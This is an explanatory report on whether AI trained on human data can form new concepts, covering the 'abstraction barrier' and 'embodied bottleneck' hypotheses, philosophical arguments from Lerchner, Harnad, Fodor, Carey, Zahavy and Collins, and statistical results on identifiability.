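# The abstraction barrier and the embodied bottleneck: whether AI can discover new concepts from raw data

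## The two hypotheses and the terms they use

The abstraction barrier is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) systems trained mainly on human text and other human products cannot go beyond the concepts that people already have. The embodied bottleneck is the related claim that physical experiments limit how fast AI can discover new concepts about the physical world, because those concepts have to be tested and extra computing power does not make a chemical react or a cell divide any sooner. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow once AI reaches roughly human level, sets out both ideas under these names.

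They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks. ASI (artificial superintelligence) would outperform large organisations of human experts at virtually everything. As a rough gauge, they picture tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. How quickly ASI might follow AGI depends partly on whether the two hypotheses are true.

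In this report, a concept is a reusable way of grouping or describing things that supports prediction and reasoning, such as "force" or "number". Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Douglas Hofstadter's shorter definition, "a package of analogies", which emphasizes reuse because someone who has the concept can see how a new case resembles old ones. A primitive is a concept used as a basic building block, without being spelled out in terms of other concepts each time. For example, a physicist writes "velocity" instead of "rate of change of position", then uses it to define acceleration and momentum. Raw data are sensor readings or measurements that nobody has yet sorted into human categories. Rawness is a matter of degree. A photograph is rawer than its caption, but a person still chose where to point the camera.

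### How a language model comes to have concepts

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the stage called pretraining, developers split a body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network assign, at every position, a probability to each token that might come next. The penalty for a guess is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. An optimisation program adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over collections that can run to trillions of tokens.

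Concepts arise in the network's representations, the lists of numbers in which it encodes its input, although no step of the training procedure refers to them. For example, the input might be "The wardrobe was too heavy to push, so they". If the network's numbers for wardrobes, pianos and stalled cars have something in common, what it learns about one also applies to the others, and the penalty falls. After enough training, the shared part serves many of the same functions in the network as the concept "heavy" does in a person's thinking.

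Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, point out that such training rewards abstraction only indirectly. A representation survives to the extent that it improves prediction of the training text, and the objective contains no reward for detecting that a vocabulary is inadequate and adding to it. People wrote the text using human concepts, so those concepts are mostly what helps to predict it, and in this sense a model inherits them. The model may also hold other concepts, because a regularity that no writer named could improve prediction too, but nothing in pretraining would mark it as a discovery.

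Models are also no longer trained only by pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year later stages of training have begun to match and exceed pretraining in the computing power they use. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks. The model attempts a problem, a verifier (any procedure that scores an answer, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker) returns a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model therefore learns from the results of its own attempts as well as from what people wrote. This weakens the premise that its training is mainly human, though it is hard to say by how much. As Cao and Yang stress, the task, the permitted form of an answer and the standard of success usually still come from outside the model. Developers also generally freeze the parameters before release,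 so a useful idea from one session is lost unless somebody stores it.

### From inherited concepts to a speed limit

*From AGI to ASI* argues that today's models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already turned into symbols. People formed those concepts from non-linguistic experience, by proposing ideas about the world and testing them over millennia. Genewein and colleagues assert that current models have no mechanism for arriving at "force" or "causality" from scratch, and they illustrate this with an imagined model whose training text stops before Newton. On this view, benchmark scores are probably rising quickly because models are mastering problems that people have defined and can check. The rise would therefore be poor evidence that models will surpass human reasoning as fast as they are approaching it.

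To reach "true ASI", a system would therefore have to manage grounded concept discovery, which means forming stable new concepts directly from raw data and testing them against the world. The embodied bottleneck is the limit that physical experiments put on the speed of this testing. An AI system might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the experiments take. Chemical reactions and moving matter take time, and no simulation follows a novel organism or the weather precisely enough for long enough to replace observation. The last step concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which then speeds up the research further. If this loop has to wait for physical experiments, intelligence might grow at the rate of empirical science rather than the rate of computing power. The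 size of that slowdown has to be calculated.

The step to "true ASI" looks the least secure. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by performance, and a system might conceivably outperform ten thousand specialists through speed, memory and endless recombination of existing human concepts. They partly concede this, writing that the barrier might cap a single AI instance at about human level while a large collective of instances still reached ASI. Software is easy to copy, and copies can share what they learn at high bandwidth. Genewein and colleagues cite a back-of-the-envelope estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the population of running AIs would grow about 25-fold a year. Such a collective might get past the barrier, or it might only work faster behind it. Human concepts did come from whole societies, which favours the first possibility. But members of a human society differ in training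 and experience, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collective of near-identical models would gain from adding more of them.

Interactive learning is the other main counter. Agents that act in an environment gather data that no person wrote, and with a good simulator, the supply grows with computing power. Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. This probably helps less than it first appears to when programmers wrote the simulator from physics they already knew. The agent may well form concepts that are new to it, but it can hardly discover a law of nature that the programmers left out. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest that reaching ASI may require systems that form abstractions from real sensor data and refine them by acting in the physical world. They also place the barrier among several known weaknesses, including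 hallucination, that have eased somewhat with newer models, though they do not claim that the easing will continue.

They cite a counterargument from Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist, who argues that people form deep abstractions out of necessity. A human brain processes far more information than it can take in or give out, so people must compress what they know to plan and to talk to one another. A machine that can read several books in seconds doesn't have the same need to compress, so it may never develop such abstractions, or may develop very different ones.

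The report was posted on 12 June 2026 and has since been revised. The revision did not change the wording of the barrier and bottleneck passage or the glossary entry for the barrier. Its summary adds a related difficulty, the "Evaluation Problem", in which self-improvement may stall or degenerate if developers cannot scale up reliable feedback as fast as the systems that need it. That would slow the same loop, including in purely digital research.

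### Where the two hypotheses come apart

The bottleneck does not depend on the barrier, although Genewein and colleagues introduce it as a consequence, because if progress needs new concepts from sensor data, then it needs experiments. A machine that could freely form new concepts about biology would still have to grow cells to find out which of them are true. Their report lists limits that apply to any ASI, however inventive, including that the physical world runs in real time and that building things takes time and energy. In its discussion of recursive self-improvement, digital researchers running at superhuman speed have to wait for the outcomes of experiments. Its research agenda also lists the bottleneck under "Research Gets Harder", separately from the barrier. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents in industry, likewise pairs each hypothesis with its own measurement.

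In mathematics, a machine could be stuck behind the abstraction barrier without facing the embodied bottleneck. Cao and Yang give negative numbers, matrices and eigenvalues as examples of new primitives, none of which needed laboratory confirmation. A computer can check a formal proof without interacting with the physical world.

Mathematicians may still have to wait, for a different reason. A proof checker tests whether a theorem follows from certain definitions, but not whether the definitions were worth making. Cao and Yang call this the verifier gap and distinguish it from slow testing. A drug candidate may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. Much of the value of a concept such as "entropy" or "gene" lay in theories and experiments that nobody could have described before the concept existed, so no scoring procedure available at the time could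 have measured that value in full.

The bottleneck also affects some kinds of research more than others. Research on AI software consists largely of running programs, so its speed depends on access to computers, whereas making better chips depends on factories. Genewein and colleagues describe the constraint most directly when they apply it to loops of *hardware* self-improvement. This is a narrower claim than that all AI progress must slow to the pace of laboratory work.

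### A test for a new primitive

Whether a machine has got past the barrier depends on what counts as a new concept, and almost any fresh combination of old ideas can look like one. Cao and Yang offer a definition precise enough to calculate with. Fix a language (a stock of primitives), a family of tasks and a search budget. For each task f, let L(f) be the length in bits of the shortest solution that search can find within the budget, and let L(f) be infinite if search finds none. Now add a primitive π, whose own definition takes L(π) bits, and write L′(f) for the new solution lengths. The primitive passes if it meets two conditions:

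- It repays its cost across the family: L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f).
- It brings unsolved tasks within reach: for some tasks, L(f) is infinite and L′(f) is finite.

Suppose that search can find any solution of up to 100 bits, and that ten tasks have solutions of 90 bits each, for a total of 900. Adding a primitive that takes 60 bits to define shortens each solution to 60 bits, so the total falls to 60 + 600 = 660 bits. With only two tasks the total would stay at 180 bits, and with one it would rise from 90 to 120, so a label for a single case does not qualify. An eleventh task has a shortest solution of 130 bits, which search cannot find. With the primitive, the solution takes 95 bits, and search can find it.

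The change to the eleventh task is large because each additional bit doubles the number of candidates. A blind search up to 130 bits has to cover about a billion times as many as a search up to 100. The primitive and the 95-bit solution total 155 bits, which is longer than the direct solution, but the task becomes feasible because the work is split into two shorter searches. The system still has to identify which 60-bit fragment, out of an enormous number, is worth keeping, and the other ten tasks help it do that.

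The published inequality needs a small correction. Cao and Yang sum over the whole family, including tasks that search could not solve before, and a single such task makes the right-hand side infinite. Any primitive that makes every task solvable then passes the cost condition, however long its definition. If one task remains unsolved, both sides are infinite and the primitive fails. The example avoids both problems by applying the cost condition only to the ten tasks that were already solvable.

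Even with the repair, the test's result depends on the search budget. If search could run to 130 bits, the eleventh task would be solvable without the new primitive, which would still save space but wouldn't make any new task solvable. On this definition, then, enough computing power can move the barrier. The test also doesn't show whether a concept is new to humanity or only to the machine, a distinction that Genewein and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Margaret Boden. A machine that worked out "number" by itself would have an idea that was new only to itself, though that would already be strong evidence about what machines can do. And a primitive can shorten the description of every observation so far and then fail in the next experiment, so one that passes the test still needs physical checks.

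### Three strengths of the barrier claim

The mildest version of the barrier claim is that AI has not yet formed a new primitive of the important kind. Cao and Yang imagine a model with no mathematical training that sees five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they ask whether it would come up with "number" and keep the concept for later use. "No current system does this", they write, although they report no experiment. They rank AI systems on four levels. Systems at the first level answer within a fixed set of concepts. Systems at the second add a loop of trial and scoring, such as FunSearch, which uses a language model to write programs and an automatic scorer to select among them. Systems at the third build reusable pieces inside a domain that people have set up. These include DreamCoder, a program that turns recurring fragments of its own solutions into a library of functions,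 and Cao and Yang accept that it does a bounded version of what they are asking for. They place no current system at the fourth level, where a system would invent primitives across domains and revise its own standards for judging them.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using Boden's three kinds of creativity. They suggest that AI has so far mostly combined familiar ideas or explored a space that people laid out, as when the program AlphaGo found a move that astonished Go experts. In their view, it has not yet created a new conceptual space, as the founders of quantum theory did. Claims like this are only about what AI has done so far. One good counterexample would refute them, and even without one, they give little guidance about what AI will do next year.

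A stronger version, which the glossary of *From AGI to ASI* uses to define the barrier, is that models trained on human concepts *cannot* discover new ones from raw data. This is a claim about a training method, so a list of things that models have not done supports it only weakly. A reason why the method must fail would support it better, as would experiments in which such models keep failing as they grow. The claim does not apply to machines trained in other ways, including ones that learn from cameras and instruments. What it covers is also becoming less clear, because reinforcement learning is taking up more of the training and "trained on human concepts" describes less of what developers do.

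The strongest version of the abstraction barrier holds that computation alone can never produce a new primitive. Alexander Lerchner, who formulated the barrier and co-wrote the report, argues that only an experiencing agent can map physical reality to symbols. This is hard to reconcile with the report's proposed remedy, which is for machines to learn abstractions from sensor data through interaction. A computer with sensors and robot arms is still a computer, so if Lerchner is right, the remedy would fail unless the machine also had experiences, and it makes sense only if the fault lies in the training.

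Marcus Hutter, another co-author, devised the theory that most directly challenges the strongest version. His AIXI is an idealised agent that starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, updates the weights as observations arrive and chooses actions accordingly. It is given no human vocabulary, but its hypotheses include any program that captures a regularity in the world. No one can build AIXI, because it is not computable, and the known general-purpose approximations need impractical amounts of computing power. The theory does show that if the world itself is computable, prediction and action do not in principle require concepts borrowed from people. Lerchner could reply that AIXI receives its observations already encoded as symbols, and he holds that only an agent with experience can take the step from physical reality to symbols.

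## Philosophical arguments that new concepts must come from outside the machine

Lerchner's view that only an experiencing agent can supply symbols comes from a theory of consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that running a program can never produce experience, and he says little about scientific discovery. He presents the argument as his own and not as the position of Google DeepMind, his employer, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). It has three steps:

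1. The physical states of a device, such as its voltages, vary continuously. Before anyone can describe the device as computing, someone has to sort those states into a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
2. Physics doesn't settle which sorting is right or what the symbols mean. Only an agent with experiences, whom Lerchner calls the mapmaker, can settle it.
3. Computation therefore presupposes experience, and cannot be what produces it.

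To support the second step, Lerchner imagines a device that runs through a fixed series of voltages. The series can be read as a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of stock prices, depending on the key used to decode it. Nothing in the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. Lerchner accepts that a transistor settles into stable states on its own, but he thinks that treating such a state as a symbol is a separate act.

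Some philosophers reject the second step. Gualtiero Piccinini defines computation as the manipulation of "digits", which are states that a device distinguishes through its own organisation, regardless of what they mean. Lerchner replies that somebody still has to decide which range of voltages counts as one digit. This reply seems hasty, because the next component in a circuit responds in nearly the same way to 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts whether or not anyone is watching. At least part of the sorting is therefore physical, though the meaning may not be. The dispute extends beyond AI. *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, by the philosopher who wrote *The Idealized Mind* (2025), criticises Piccinini's account and accuses Egan of confusing a computational model with the system it models. Egan denies this.

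### From experience to discovery

The three steps, even if they hold, are only about experience, so Lerchner still has to connect experience to concepts, the subject of the abstraction barrier. He argues that physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation, in that order. On his account, an agent acquires the concept "red" by having many experiences of red things and filtering out everything that differs between them. He considers the objection that a clustering algorithm, which groups similar data points without being told the categories, already does this. He grants that the algorithm can find what stays constant across a group, but he calls the result "merely a compressed address" rather than a concept, because no experience of red unites the group.

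A good deal then depends on what the word "concept" means. If it is enough for a concept to be useful in prediction and reasoning, a machine might find one without experiencing anything. Suppose that a program receives only the velocities of 20 carts before and after they collide in pairs on a smooth, level track. For any two carts, the ratio between their changes in velocity is the same in every collision, however fast they were moving. The ratios also fit together, so the ratio for carts 1 and 2 and the ratio for carts 1 and 3 give the ratio for carts 2 and 3. The program can therefore assign each cart one number, m, such that

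m₁Δv₁ = −m₂Δv₂

for every pair, where Δv is a cart's change in velocity. After 19 collisions, one between cart 1 and each of the others, it can predict the ratio for the 171 pairs that have never met. The number is the cart's mass, measured in units of cart 1, and it was not in the data. A person did choose to record velocities, so the data were far from raw, but the arithmetic works whether or not the program has experiences.

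Lerchner could answer that the number becomes the concept "mass" only when a physicist reads it. Even if he is right, this would not establish the barrier. He holds that a machine would carry out the same physical operations even if its symbols referred to nothing, and he expects developers to build highly capable AGI that has no feelings. He points out that simulating photosynthesis produces no glucose, but the product of a discovery is information, and a formula that predicts collisions is equally useful whether a conscious being or a program found it. If people can take a new primitive from a machine and use it, the machine has got past the barrier in the sense that matters for scientific progress.

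Lerchner also makes a weaker claim that this reply does not address. A living organism sorts its surroundings under pressure to survive, so some differences matter to it and others don't. A machine has no such needs, and its standards of relevance come from whatever score its developers chose. It might find many regularities but have no basis for favoring the important ones. Cao and Yang similarly say that standards of success come from outside the model. Lerchner's weaker claim is about how training works, and experiments can test it.

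### Sensors, bodies and the meaning of words

Lerchner says that a body would not supply what he thinks AI is missing, and he calls the opposite view the transduction fallacy. A robot's sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a number, a program manipulates the number, and a motor turns the output back into force. The program only handles numbers. Lerchner compares this to a weather model, which does not become the atmosphere when live instruments are attached to it. Some critics point to robots in which a neural network runs directly from sensors to motors, with no stage that a person could read. He answers that the chips still store floating-point numbers, a finite alphabet that engineers designed. He thinks analog chips would not help either, because someone must still choose which of their states count as the output.

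Lerchner does concede that an embodied agent solves the "referential aspect" of the symbol grounding problem, meaning it can connect its symbols to a stream of data from the world. This concession matters more for discovery than the fallacy does, because a system needs that connection to make predictions and find out that they are wrong. So the remedy that Genewein and colleagues propose, learning from real sensor data through interaction, could work even if Lerchner is right that the machine would feel nothing.

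Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything the words refer to. Harnad argued that if a machine defines all its symbols through other symbols, any meaning they have must come from the people who interpret them. He proposed connecting the most basic symbols to the senses. A neural network would learn which features of sensory input distinguish horses from other things, and "horse" would be the name of that category. Other symbols could then be defined by combining these grounded ones. For example, someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience can recognise their first zebra from the description "a striped horse".

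A language model trained only on text resembles the learner with the dictionary, but Harnad's learner has only a small book of definitions, while the model's training text is a huge record of how people with working senses talk about the world. The relations between words in that record reflect relations between things, at least roughly. But text provides no way to check a new idea that nobody has written about. Harnad's remedy is sensors and a neural network, and a machine can have both. His argument therefore counts against learning from text alone and gives no reason to think that computers in general face a barrier.

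The roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, also from 1990. He argued that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, and that researchers should begin with robots that perceive and move and leave abstract reasoning until later. He built his robots from layers of simple behaviours that linked sensors to motors, without a detailed internal model, because "the world is its own best model". In his writing of this period he also pointed out that perception and movement took most of evolutionary history to develop, while language and logic took only a brief final stretch. He took this to mean that reasoning is easy once perception and movement are in place.

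AI has not developed in that order. Zahavy (2026) points out in *LLMs can't jump* that systems with no body reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. Brooks may still be right about physical concepts, but not all advanced reasoning requires a body.

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) summarises what 30 researchers from several fields made of these questions at a 2018 workshop. Infants appear to understand other people's goals only once they can reach for objects themselves, and adults seem to grasp some abstract ideas by mentally simulating physical actions. Mitchell notes that this evidence is controversial. It also concerns how animals come to understand things, so it doesn't rule out other ways. She also observes that having a body isn't enough, since robot vacuum cleaners sense and act on their surroundings but nobody thinks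 they understand much. People and animals also have core knowledge, including notions of objects, events and causes that are present at birth or develop very early. If this is what machines lack, they would need to start with the right concepts, which adding a camera would not provide.

### Fodor's argument that learning cannot add concepts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that every learner is in this position. He made the case in *The Language of Thought* (1975), and again in a debate with the psychologist Jean Piaget and others that appeared in print in 1980. It runs as follows:

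1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things fall under it, and to confirm the hypothesis with examples.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis only out of concepts that it already has.
3. A learner must therefore already be able to express any concept that it learns, and learning never increases what it can express.

Fodor argues that primitive concepts come from somewhere other than learning, which in humans means biology. Suppose an experimenter shows someone a series of cards and says which are "blick", and the person works out that "blick" means red and square. They must already have been able to think "red and square", so they have learned only a new word for it. A primitive concept such as "red" could not be learned this way either, because the only hypothesis that fits already uses that concept.

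Applied to AI, the argument implies that a machine's primitives must come from its designers. But it applies equally to people, so it can't explain why Newton could arrive at "force" and a machine could not, unless evolution gave people a much richer set of primitives than any developer could give a machine. Many philosophers and psychologists also find it hard to believe that Stone Age people could already express "carburettor" in their thoughts, and have concluded that one of the premises must be wrong.

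In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey tried to show how learning could add something new. Her main example is how children acquire whole numbers. According to Carey, infants have one system that tracks up to three or four objects exactly, and another that estimates larger quantities well enough to tell 8 dots from 16 but not 8 from 9. Neither can represent "exactly seven". At about two, children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" as a chant with no numerical meaning. Over the next year or more they work out what "one" means, then "two", then "three". At some point they notice that each next word means one more object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. Through this process, which Carey calls bootstrapping, the words get from their positions in the list a meaning that neither infant system could express.

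Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected to an earlier version of this account in 2006. A child who understands the words up to "three" has no evidence that the list of number words goes on forever rather than looping back to the beginning, as the days of the week do. Children who choose the endless list must already lean towards something very like the number system, so bootstrapping seems to rely on part of what it is supposed to explain. Rips and his colleagues have a point, but a preference for one pattern over another is much less than a full concept of number. Machine learning researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias, and every learner needs some.

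For AI, the more useful reply to Fodor is to separate what a language can express from what a limited search can find in it. Engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A learner that starts with NAND alone can therefore already "express" every circuit, and by Fodor's standard it gains nothing when it invents the adder. But the invention makes larger circuits much easier to find. A standard circuit for adding two 32-bit numbers uses 288 NAND gates, and blind trial and error would not find a working circuit of that size in the lifetime of the universe. A learner that has found and kept the nine-gate circuit for adding a single column only has to link 32 copies of it.

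General-purpose programming languages are in the same position, because they can express any computable concept from the start. Fodor's conclusion is true of them but sets no interesting limit. For this reason, Cao and Yang's proposed definition of a new primitive depends on a search budget. Fodor's argument also does not address which fragments to keep.

The first premise is also a poor description of how neural networks learn. Training changes millions or billions of parameters by small amounts, and no step consists of stating a hypothesis and looking for confirming cases. If every function that the network could compute, under any setting of its parameters, counted as a hypothesis it already has, an untrained network would possess the concept "heavy" before it had seen any data, and "possess" would mean very little. Fodor could instead say that the network acquires its concepts by a process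 that isn't learning, but the name of the process doesn't matter for the abstraction barrier as long as the network ends up with the concept.

### Einstein's premises

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more concerned with how a scientist arrives at a theory's starting assumptions. He uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction goes from a rule (all the beans in this bag are white) and a case (these beans came from the bag) to a result (these beans are white). Induction goes from many cases and results to the rule. Abduction starts with a result that needs explaining, such as some white beans on a table, and proposes an explanation, perhaps that they came from the bag. Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing new rules, and says language models cannot do this kind of reasoning.

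Zahavy's argument is about general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He says induction could not have produced it, because induction works by reducing prediction errors and Newton's theory had almost none. Deduction could not have produced the premises of general relativity, because deduction has to start from premises. Einstein found them by imagining what a body would feel. A language model has no bodily experience to draw on, and Zahavy concludes that it is "structurally incapable" of making the same discovery.

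This outline of the history follows Zahavy, who relies mainly on the historian and philosopher of science John Norton. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 covered only observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory, Einstein realized that someone falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life. He then argued that being in a gravitational field is physically equivalent to being accelerated. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity bends light and slows clocks, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help with the geometry of curved spaces. They came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak, static fields. Einstein spent two more years on a defective theory before he published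 the final equations on 25 November 1915.

Zahavy is right that astronomers faced no crisis. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, and they explained it with an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. But the absence of a crisis does not mean that there was nothing to learn from. In Newton's physics, a body has an inertial mass mᵢ, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass m_g, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Where the strength of gravity is g, the body falls with acceleration

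a = (m_g / mᵢ) g

All bodies fall alike only if inertial and gravitational mass are always equal. By Einstein's time, experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion, and Newton's theory offered no reason for it. A program that minimized only prediction error would have ignored the coincidence, but one that also favored shorter descriptions would have had a reason to replace the two quantities with one. This signal would not by itself lead to curved spacetime, but it is the one Einstein mentions in the passage Zahavy quotes about his happiest thought. Einstein says the idea gave "deep physical meaning" to the peculiar experimental law that everything falls with the same acceleration.

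Zahavy responds to the appeal to short descriptions by arguing that the simplicity of general relativity was visible only afterwards. He says a program seeking compression would have added a planet rather than adopt a complicated new geometry. That is plausible for a program that must improve its theory at every step, but a search that can accept a worse theory for a while, as Einstein did, would not necessarily stop at the extra planet.

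By Zahavy's own account, Einstein was also troubled by a conflict between the theory of gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, in which fields carried forces through space. Zahavy allows that an AI system could find this sort of contradiction by searching the literature, much as it finds bugs in code. He thinks that finding the fix is a different problem. But since he grants that contradictions can start a search, the lack of anomalous data doesn't show that a machine would have had no reason to begin one. Data also played a part near the end, when the defective theory's wrong orbit for Mercury became one of Einstein's reasons for abandoning it. The new theory gave the right orbit a week before he had the final equations.

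Bodily imagination also may not have contributed much to Einstein's thought. If an observer and a ball both fall with acceleration g, the ball's acceleration relative to the observer is g − g = 0. A machine that has never felt anything can do that subtraction. The thought became important because Einstein decided to treat it as a law for all of physics, including light. Sensation could not have told him to do that, since nobody has felt a light ray bend. Nearly everyone has felt the weight of their own body, yet the idea did not appear until 1907.

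The evidence for how Einstein reached it is mostly his own recollection. He wrote the passage about his happiest thought in about 1920. His remark that words play no part in his thinking comes from a reply to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, published in 1945, and Zahavy takes his "jump" from a diagram of discovery in a 1952 letter. People are often wrong about how they solved a problem even a week later, and Einstein gave these accounts up to 45 years later. Zahavy says he is not a historian and relies on established sources, which is reasonable, but a claim about what machines are structurally unable to do needs stronger evidence.

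A single case could not establish it anyway, and this one was selected because data were scarce. In quantum theory, by comparison, new measurements led to a new primitive. In 1900 Max Planck tried to fit measurements of the radiation from hot bodies and had to assume that energy comes in discrete amounts. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy's argument also draws on Archimedes, but the story of the bath is a legend. In the paper, he mentions Kepler's mystical belief in the importance of the Sun as another source of discovery. That belief was a strong prior conviction, not a bodily feeling, which suggests that a scientist needs some reason to prefer a few hypotheses out of very many. A body might be one source of such reasons.

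Zahavy's claim about language models is narrower than his title suggests. He concedes that they can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with a list of diseases, The Decoder reports. He also thinks that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. He doubts that models can come up with explanations for which nobody has written a template. Researchers don't have a clear picture even of models' ability to choose among known explanations. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) call the capacity of language models to infer hidden explanations for observed behaviour "poorly understood", and they built a test for it. Researchers can examine parts of Zahavy's claim directly by training models on text from before a discovery.

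Zahavy's remedy is to give AI systems world models, learned models that predict how an environment responds to actions. A video generator can show an apple falling just because unsupported apples usually fall in its training videos. In a system such as Google DeepMind's Genie, an agent can intervene, and he hopes later versions will let it do the equivalent of cutting the elevator's cable to see what happens. But a simulator learned from video, like one written by programmers, can hardly reveal physics that never went into it. Gravity bends light far too little for the effect to show up in ordinary video, so the machine would still have to guess that the effect exists and rely on astronomers to test the guess.

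Zahavy's remedy, a world model, is itself a program, so if it worked, computation would have produced new premises without any experience in Lerchner's sense. Both men say that AI lacks a connection to the physical world, but Zahavy thinks engineers might be able to supply it, while Lerchner thinks they never could.

### Scientific communities and their language

The sociologist of science Harry Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that AI lacks immersion in a society. He published the essay in September 2026, shortly after OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Collins argues that frontier science involves deciding what to look for and what counts as a result, and that scientists need new language for problems nobody foresaw. He holds that language belongs to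 groups, since no individual controls how English develops, and that people pick up a group's knowledge by immersion. Language models have learned from what such groups have written, but they have not been immersed in the work of practising scientists. Collins concludes that they cannot make a genuine discovery at the frontier.

Collins's argument does not depend on consciousness. He says that a perfect imitation of human intelligence would satisfy him, and that for all he knows everyone he has met is a zombie. He asks whether engineers can build such an imitation and answers "Not yet", which is a much weaker claim than Lerchner's.

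He also accepts that in what he calls "hypernormal" science, computers can make discoveries that people never could. Researchers in such fields agree on the entities and relationships involved and lack only the resources to explore them all. His main example is predicting how proteins fold. He contrasts this with the work of Kepler, who had to establish the laws of planetary motion before anyone agreed on what the data were. The program BACON, which its makers credited with rediscovering those laws in the 1980s, received data that already fitted them.

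Collins is persuasive about how a concept becomes established. A new term, however good, does not change a science if no other scientist adopts it. But a term must be proposed before it can be adopted, and his argument has less bearing on who or what can propose it. Physicists could take up a quantity found by a machine, name it and argue about it as they would with a colleague's idea. The discovery would then depend on a community even though it did not originate in a human mind.

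Whether machines could become members of such a community is partly an engineering question. A released model's parameters are frozen, so it can't absorb a laboratory's changing vocabulary as a new doctoral student does. A model that kept learning from researchers' conversations, failed experiments and disagreements would be much closer to the immersion that Collins describes. It would still depend on the researchers to build the instruments, take the readings and decide which readings are noise, work that Collins stresses. A machine that receives only the cleaned-up results inherits those decisions along with the data.

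## Mathematical results on what data alone can reveal

Even if a machine received the raw readings, including those a laboratory would discard as noise, and had unlimited time to study them, it might be unable to work out what produced them. Statisticians call this the problem of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different values of its unknown quantities always lead to different data in the long run, so that enough data rule out every value but one. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the example of a computer program that imitates a coin. The program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" if the number is zero or more. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so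 does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6, so no number of tosses can distinguish them. A bigger neural network would not help, because identifiability depends on the model and the kind of data, not on the method of analysis.

### Hidden factors

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain the observations, as mass did for the colliding carts. Suppose that pupils' exam results depend on two latent variables, verbal ability V and numerical ability N. These are independent of each other, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define "overall ability" G and "balance" D:

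G = (V + N)/√2 and D = (V − N)/√2

G and D also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. Any exam result that is a weighted sum of V and N is also a weighted sum of G and D. The results therefore fit "verbal and numerical ability" and "overall ability and balance" equally well, however many pupils sit the exams.

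On a graph, the axes for G and D are the axes for V and N turned by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work as well. The joint density, (1/2π)e^(−(V² + N²)/2), depends only on a pupil's distance from the centre, which stays the same when the axes turn. There are also too few equations. With ten exams and ten factors, there are 100 weights to find, but a Gaussian distribution gives only 55 equations, one for each variance and covariance.

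The data fit V and N no better than G and D because these factors are Gaussian. If V and N were spread evenly between two limits, the pupils would fill a square on the graph, which would look like a diamond from the turned axes. Pupils with extreme values of G would then always have D near zero, so G and D would not be independent and the data would favour V and N. A method called independent component analysis uses this kind of dependence to recover non-Gaussian factors from weighted sums, apart from their order and scale. Engineers use it to separate signals that mix before reaching their sensors.

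In camera images, though, the factors do not combine as weighted sums. When an object moves to the left, the pixel values change in a more complicated way. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999) proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the factors can combine in any way, infinitely many sets of independent factors fit the data. For example, a person's weight percentile among people of the same height is independent of height, and the two together determine the person's weight. Height and this percentile could therefore be the true independent factors behind data on height and weight, but weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight fit the data equally well.

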